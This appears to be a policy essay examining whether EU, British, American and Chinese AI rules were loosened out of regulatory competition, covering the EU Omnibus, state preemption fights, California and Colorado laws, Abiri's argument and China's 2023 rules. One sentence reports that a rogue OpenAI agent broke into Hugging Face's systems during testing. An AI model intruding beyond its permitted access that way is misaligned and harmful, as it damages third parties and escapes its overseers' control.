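Draghi's own argument is closer to regulatory competition, because he measures Europe's regulatory burden against that of its rivals. But it differs from a race to the bottom in that American loosening cannot have prompted it, since he made his case before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. That loosening could still have made Draghi's argument more persuasive in Brussels, and CEPA asked whether Europe's second thoughts were a "Washington effect".

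Those who passed the Omnibus disagreed about its purpose. In European Parliament's *AI Act*, the press release on the final vote, Kokalari said it must become simpler for technology companies to start in Europe and "to stay in Europe". Michael McNamara, who led the work with her, said the law was about legal certainty and preserved the Act's structure. The Council, in an announcement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Kokalari's statement is the clearest evidence that some legislators feared losing companies, but she did not speak for all 423 members who voted for the text.

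### Lobbying and American pressure

Many companies asked for a delay. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. According to Niestadt, the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, then asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the dates in the law.

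That match is weaker evidence of lobbying influence than it seems, because the Commission had already proposed both dates as the latest possible ones. On other points companies got less than they wanted. CCIA asked for a year to add marks to AI-generated content, but the law gives existing systems four months. Telecoms companies wanted the high-risk duties to wait until a year after the standards were ready. Many industries wanted their own product laws to replace the Act's requirements, but the law made this change in full only for machinery. The lobbying probably helped put a delay on the agenda but did not determine the whole result.

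The American government also pressed the EU. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was planning to pause parts of the AI Act amid intense pressure from large technology companies and the US government. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. Reuters relayed the story in *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) but could not immediately verify it. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to looser digital rules in general.

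Loosening rules under this kind of pressure would not be a race to the bottom. In a race, a government loosens its rules because business might move. Here, a foreign government threatens to tax steel exports unless the rules change, and the threat might work even if no AI company intended to leave.

The content of the Omnibus makes it unlikely that Washington's wishes decided the outcome. American companies build most of the models subject to the Act's heaviest duties, and the Omnibus kept those duties. It gave the AI Office sole power, with some exceptions, to supervise systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also added a ban prompted by an American company's chatbot. Even so, the Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.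 Several groups further to the right complained that the changes did not go far enough.

### Telling a technical delay from a competitive one

If a government delays its rules for technical reasons, the delay would likely cover only the duties that companies cannot yet meet, and end when the standards are ready. If the government delays them because it fears losing companies, it would likely give relief to those most able to leave, and offer a new reason for delay once the first no longer applies.

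The first test gives a mixed result. The high-risk duties did lack standards, but the changes to the training duty and the relief for medium-sized companies show that the EU also wanted to cut costs. The second test is evidence against a race, at least one to attract laboratories. Developers of frontier models can choose where to build, yet they received almost no relief. The main relief went to companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe and cannot escape the Act by moving.

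The official explanation, that the EU postponed the duties because the standards were not ready, will look right if the standards are finished and the duties begin on 2 December 2027. It will be hard to believe if the EU postpones the duties again even though the standards are finished. The Commission has also begun a "fitness check" of all its digital laws, which may lead to further changes to the Act.

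On present evidence, the delay would probably have happened without any foreign rival, though perhaps in a different form. Competitiveness played a larger part in the other cuts. But a government can cut costs just to help the companies it already has. That motive is weaker than the fear of losing those companies, which drives a race to the bottom.

It is too early to see how investors have responded, but the size of the expected savings gives some reason to doubt that the response will be large. Mistral alone raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, when the high-risk duties were still due to begin the following August. That was four times the yearly saving the Commission expected for the whole EU. However, the Commission's estimate covers only administrative costs and leaves out products that companies never launched.

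### Britain's decision not to legislate

While the EU was still negotiating a new law, the AI Act, Britain's Conservative government asked existing regulators to oversee AI with the powers they already had. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out five principles for them to apply, including safety, transparency and fairness. The data protection authority would deal with AI that uses personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The government presented this flexibility as a way to attract AI companies and to avoid writing rules that would soon be out of date.

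Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim. No bill followed. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the legislation because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the sources were right, this is closer to a race to the bottom than anything in the Omnibus, because the government had announced a protection and then held it back for fear of losing business after a rival moved the other way.

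The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the UK government, treats Britain's lighter regulation as an advantage over places with stricter rules. It also recommends making the rules on text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU".

Britain also loosened an existing rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the GDPR's limits on decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Companies may now make more of these decisions, provided that people can challenge them and ask for a human to intervene. But personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only if the Commission accepts British data protection as adequate, which gave ministers a reason not to go much further. The Commission renewed its approval in December 2025. This is a form of the Brussels effect in which the EU limits how far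 another country loosens its rules without making it copy an EU law.

### OpenAI and the copyright dispute

The clearest example of a company arguing from regulatory arbitrage comes from the debate over copyright. In December 2024 the UK government proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI replied in 2025 that opt-outs had proved difficult to apply in the EU and asked for a broad exception instead. It told ministers that the right choice could make Britain the AI capital of Europe, implying that developers would otherwise train their models, and invest, in countries with more permissive laws.

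Companies' threat to move elsewhere is more credible for copyright than for most AI rules, because copyright law applies where the copying takes place and a company can avoid it by training in another country. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, but had to drop its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims and held that the model was not itself an infringing copy.

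The EU has tried to close this gap with the AI Act, under which any provider that sells a general-purpose model in Europe is expected to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. Britain could do the same, so OpenAI's argument holds only as long as the law depends on where a model is trained.

The argument did not prevail. Ministers stopped treating the opt-out as their preferred option after musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. The opt-out would have harmed a large domestic industry that was well able to complain. People whom a faulty AI system might injure in the future are not similarly organised, which may be why the frontier bill had fewer defenders.

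### What investors did

Britain drew large investments under light regulation, but there is little sign that the light regulation caused them. In September 2025, during a state visit by President Trump, American technology companies announced investments of £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI, with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, announced Stargate UK, a project to install thousands of AI chips.

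In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, citing the cost of energy and regulation. British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, roughly four times those in the United States in recent years. The UK had no law on frontier AI, so OpenAI must have meant other regulation, possibly planning rules or copyright, and the lack of such a law did not prevent the pause.

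Microsoft's other plans are also evidence against a simple link between AI rules and investment. In November 2025, eight days before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the company announced a $10 billion investment in a data centre hub at Sines in Portugal. The AI Act applied there, and its high-risk duties were still due to take effect in August 2026. Because the Act applies according to where AI is sold, wherever the servers are, a data centre in Portugal faces no greater burden under it than one in Britain that serves the same European customers. Land, power and connections matter more in choosing where to build.

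### A turn towards international rules

By the autumn of 2026, pressure in Britain had begun to shift towards regulating AI. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. In a speech on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

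*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. A government caught in a regulatory race would have good reason to choose this order, because strict rules would put it at a disadvantage if other countries did not adopt them. A government that only wanted to delay a difficult bill might choose the same order.

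The compact's terms should help distinguish these motives. An agreement with independent checks and a penalty for breaking it would protect Britain from being undercut and remove the main competitive reason for holding back the bill. A statement of principles would do neither, and Britain has had principles without a statute since 2023.

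## Whether the United States and China loosened their rules to compete

American and Chinese leaders have a reason to loosen AI rules because each side fears that the other will build stronger AI first. Either government may drop a safety requirement that slows its own laboratories, even if none of them would ever move abroad. In the two-country example, a government would loosen its rules even if *b* were zero, as long as it expected a large enough gain in national power.

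### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three claims are true, and he rejects all three. The claims are that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow development enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than it takes away.

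Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, as evidence against a lasting lead in AI. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Knowledge spreads as researchers change jobs and companies release models openly. Followers also benefit from falling costs, as Abiri reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in about two years.

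The trend he describes has held up better than the 1.7% figure. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still gaining ground on American ones in September 2026, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). But they remain some months behind the strongest released American models, and the leading American laboratories have better unreleased ones. User votes on everyday questions probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Costs are still falling, by about thirteenfold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026.

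A defender of the race could answer that a country can keep a lead of a few months as long as it keeps advancing, and that such a lead could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri accepts that even one year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. Defenders of the race can also cite his figures, because a short delay could erase a lead of only a few months.

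Abiri also disputes the belief that rules greatly slow companies down. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox", where firms test products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40%. IBM cleared outside data for use 58% faster after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. He admits that bad rules do slow companies down, and cites the American banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

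This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the question. A sandbox gives selected firms special help, IBM's standards were its own choice, and neither case involves a frontier model. One of Abiri's Chinese examples even counts against the idea that China loosened its rules to compete. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment, which is a long time in a contest where leads last months. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so much of that delay may have occurred because the procedure was new.

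The third assumption is that winning makes a country safer. Abiri expects fast, unregulated development to bring cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls. If rivals catch up within months, they gain the same dangerous abilities. The best reply is that a country that slows down alone still faces whatever its rival builds, and that the leading country can use its models to find and fix weaknesses before an enemy exploits them.

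Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. A rogue OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so the danger came from an American laboratory's own testing. In June, the US government briefly blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) interprets the block as a sign that Washington wanted to keep models capable of powerful cyberattacks from its adversaries. Rivalry can therefore tighten rules as well as loosen them, which is unexpected on Abiri's account.

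### What Washington removed in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order meant to maintain that leadership. Congress has not passed a binding rule to replace the reporting requirement. Federal protection therefore fell, though from a low level, because the requirement gave officials information but no power to stop a model's release.

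The stated motive for loosening American rules was rivalry with China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Washington was responding to Chinese AI models. It can hardly have been following China's example on regulation, because since 2023 China had required security assessments that no American law matched.

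Companies encouraged this thinking. As Abiri recounts, OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas, but its concern was a shortage of energy rather than regulation.

There is no good evidence that the loosening drew investment from abroad. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and Biden's order was in force all that year. Spending has grown enormously since, but so have the models' abilities and the demand for them.

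### Attempts to override state laws

With little federal law on AI, the states wrote their own. The White House and many companies want Congress to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China. Many state officials objected, including Republican governors, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

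Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it also restricts some federal funding, such as money for broadband, for states whose laws conflict with its policy. The order cannot repeal state laws, so it also called for legislation. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, that legislation would leave states free to act on child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own use of AI.

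Two later proposals offered federal duties in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September.

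| Attempt | Effect on the states | New federal duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on regulating AI | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and limits on funding | None | In force |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws about developing models | Disclosure of catastrophic risks and audits twice a year | Not enacted |
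| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |

Federal preemption can end a race between states or do the same damage as one. If A and B in the example are two states, a strict federal rule keeps both at 5, because neither may undercut the other. A federal ban on state rules that doesn't replace them leaves both at 1. The ban also stops a state from protecting its residents even if it is willing to lose business.

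Much depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which states can exceed but not go below, or a ceiling, which they can't exceed. William Cary wanted a floor for company law. The moratorium would have been a ceiling that offered almost no federal protection. The Senate draft might protect people better than most state laws do now, depending on how strict its duty of care turned out to be, but it would still prevent states from correcting its mistakes.

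Companies also complain about the cost of complying with many different laws. That cost exists even if no state is undercutting another, so it is an argument for uniform rules but not evidence of a race to the bottom.

### Whether the states undercut each other

California is the best test because so many AI companies are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, since the bill covered any company doing business in California.

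Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. Fear of losing companies may well have influenced him, though the veto message doesn't establish this.

In 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. California law previously contained none of SB 53's duties, so the bill still tightened the state's rules.

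AI companies did not then leave California en masse. In 2025, during negotiations over its corporate structure, OpenAI promised the state's attorney general that it would stay, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept releasing stronger models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but he blamed a law about gender identity in schools, and a month later he supported SB 1047.

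Other states have since added duties, which does not fit a race to the bottom. New York passed a frontier law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Illinois went further than SB 53 in July 2026 by requiring independent audits of large developers, as NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) reports. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers giving notice of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part.

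Colorado is the main exception. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and to assess their systems regularly. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was worried about its effect on the state's technology industry. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. It replaced the law in May 2026, before the law took effect.

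Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes its main duties. Companies must tell people before they use an automated system in an important decision. If they turn someone down, they must explain why within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it is deliberate or repeated.

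The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents this change favourably. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower but still significant in practice. On balance, Colorado's new law offers less protection than the old one promised. It keeps useful rights for rejected applicants but relies more on them to notice a problem and complain, whereas the old law would have required companies to look for discrimination in advance.

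Polis's worry about the industry is some evidence of regulatory competition, but Colorado was under other pressures too. Trump criticised its law by name in his December order, and xAI sued over the law in April 2026. Business groups also objected to the cost. Even after Colorado replaced the law, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply once the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

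One large company, the data-analysis software maker Palantir, did move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, but it gave no reason. Colorado's law is a poor explanation, because it would still apply to Palantir when the company does business in the state.

### The request to the G20

In September 2026 the United States asked the other G20 members to avoid new AI rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, presented the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting of ministers in North Carolina. All members endorsed them, including China and Russia. The principles are not binding, and national leaders are due to consider them at their summit in December.

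A White House official said the United States would press for G20 principles telling governments not to create new AI regulators. The Star reports that the agreed principles do this, but the text contains no such clause. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is milder than the US request. It asks governments to rely on existing law where they can and to limit new rules to gaps that existing law cannot fill. It also asks them to consider what people lose when a technology arrives late.

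This request makes more sense as help for American companies that sell AI abroad and must follow the rules there than as an attempt to attract investment. Strict rules abroad should push companies towards the United States, so a country competing for investment would want its rivals to keep them. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters that the progress of Chinese models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology.

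If governments did lower their rules in response, people could still end up with less protection, which would be close to the company-led convergence that Lancieri and colleagues feared most. China's signature is weak evidence of its own plans. At the same meeting, China's delegate, Jiang Chenghua, called for a global framework for governing AI, according to 第一财经's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

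### What China eased in 2023

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required providers to ensure that their systems' output was true and accurate, and to pass a security assessment before offering any service to the public. The final version, in July, required them only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It limited the assessments to services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, and exempted research and internal business use. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft.

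Some of the changes fixed an unworkable rule. No chatbot could guarantee true answers, so the draft's requirement would have made chatbots almost impossible to offer legally, and China had reason to change it even without a rival. The other changes look like help for industry. The economic planning ministry and five other bodies joined the internet regulator in issuing the final text, which promised to balance development with security.

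Fear that companies would leave is unlikely to explain why China loosened its rules. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based, and the government blocks most foreign chatbots, so a Chinese company gains nothing at home by moving abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, did move from China to Singapore in 2025, but according to press reports it was drawn by American capital, chips and customers. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, the Chinese government opened a review of the sale. Because the government can obstruct departures, it has less need to compete for companies by offering lenient rules.

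### New rules, but no general law

China has since added binding rules one subject at a time. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels, some visible to users and others hidden in the file. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It supports research and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. The draft required providers to step in when a user talked of suicide and to remind users to take a break after two hours.

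China has made less progress on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The omission may mean that leaders did not want to burden the industry. It also suits regulators who prefer narrow rules they can revise quickly, and it removed no existing protections.

### Lenient enforcement or political control

Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, argues that China is deliberately lenient and that this may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls China's 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed" and reports that analysts in China feared they would slow domestic companies more than Western ones. Abiri, who cites both, warns that outsiders have to infer the Chinese government's motives from public statements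 and revised drafts, because its internal debates are closed.

The two views are compatible if they describe different parts of the system. China has strict requirements that a company must meet before it opens a chatbot to the public, but many companies can meet them. They had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. Zhang's argument is more convincing for what happens afterwards, when regulators have to decide how hard to pursue a company they also want to succeed. The number of rules doesn't show how often regulators enforce them.

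Political control explains where China's rules are strict better than safety does. A government worried mainly about dangerous capabilities would want to monitor laboratories, since a model can cause harm before its release. China's 2023 rules exempt laboratory work and concentrate on services that reach a mass audience. Under technical guidance from February 2024, providers were to test their models against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The guidance mentions long-term dangers, including help with biological weapons, only as something developers should keep in mind.

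Politics is only part of the explanation. The same list includes discrimination, privacy and copyright, and the rules on labels and companion chatbots address fraud and harm to children as well as political speech. China regulates what a chatbot may tell the public far more than the United States does, but California and Illinois now impose clearer duties on developers than China does for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

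The Chinese rules also protect only people in China. The 2023 measures do not cover a company that offers a model solely to foreign users, even if that model is one of the most capable that anyone can download. This is the export problem Smuha described, since much of any harm falls on people abroad.
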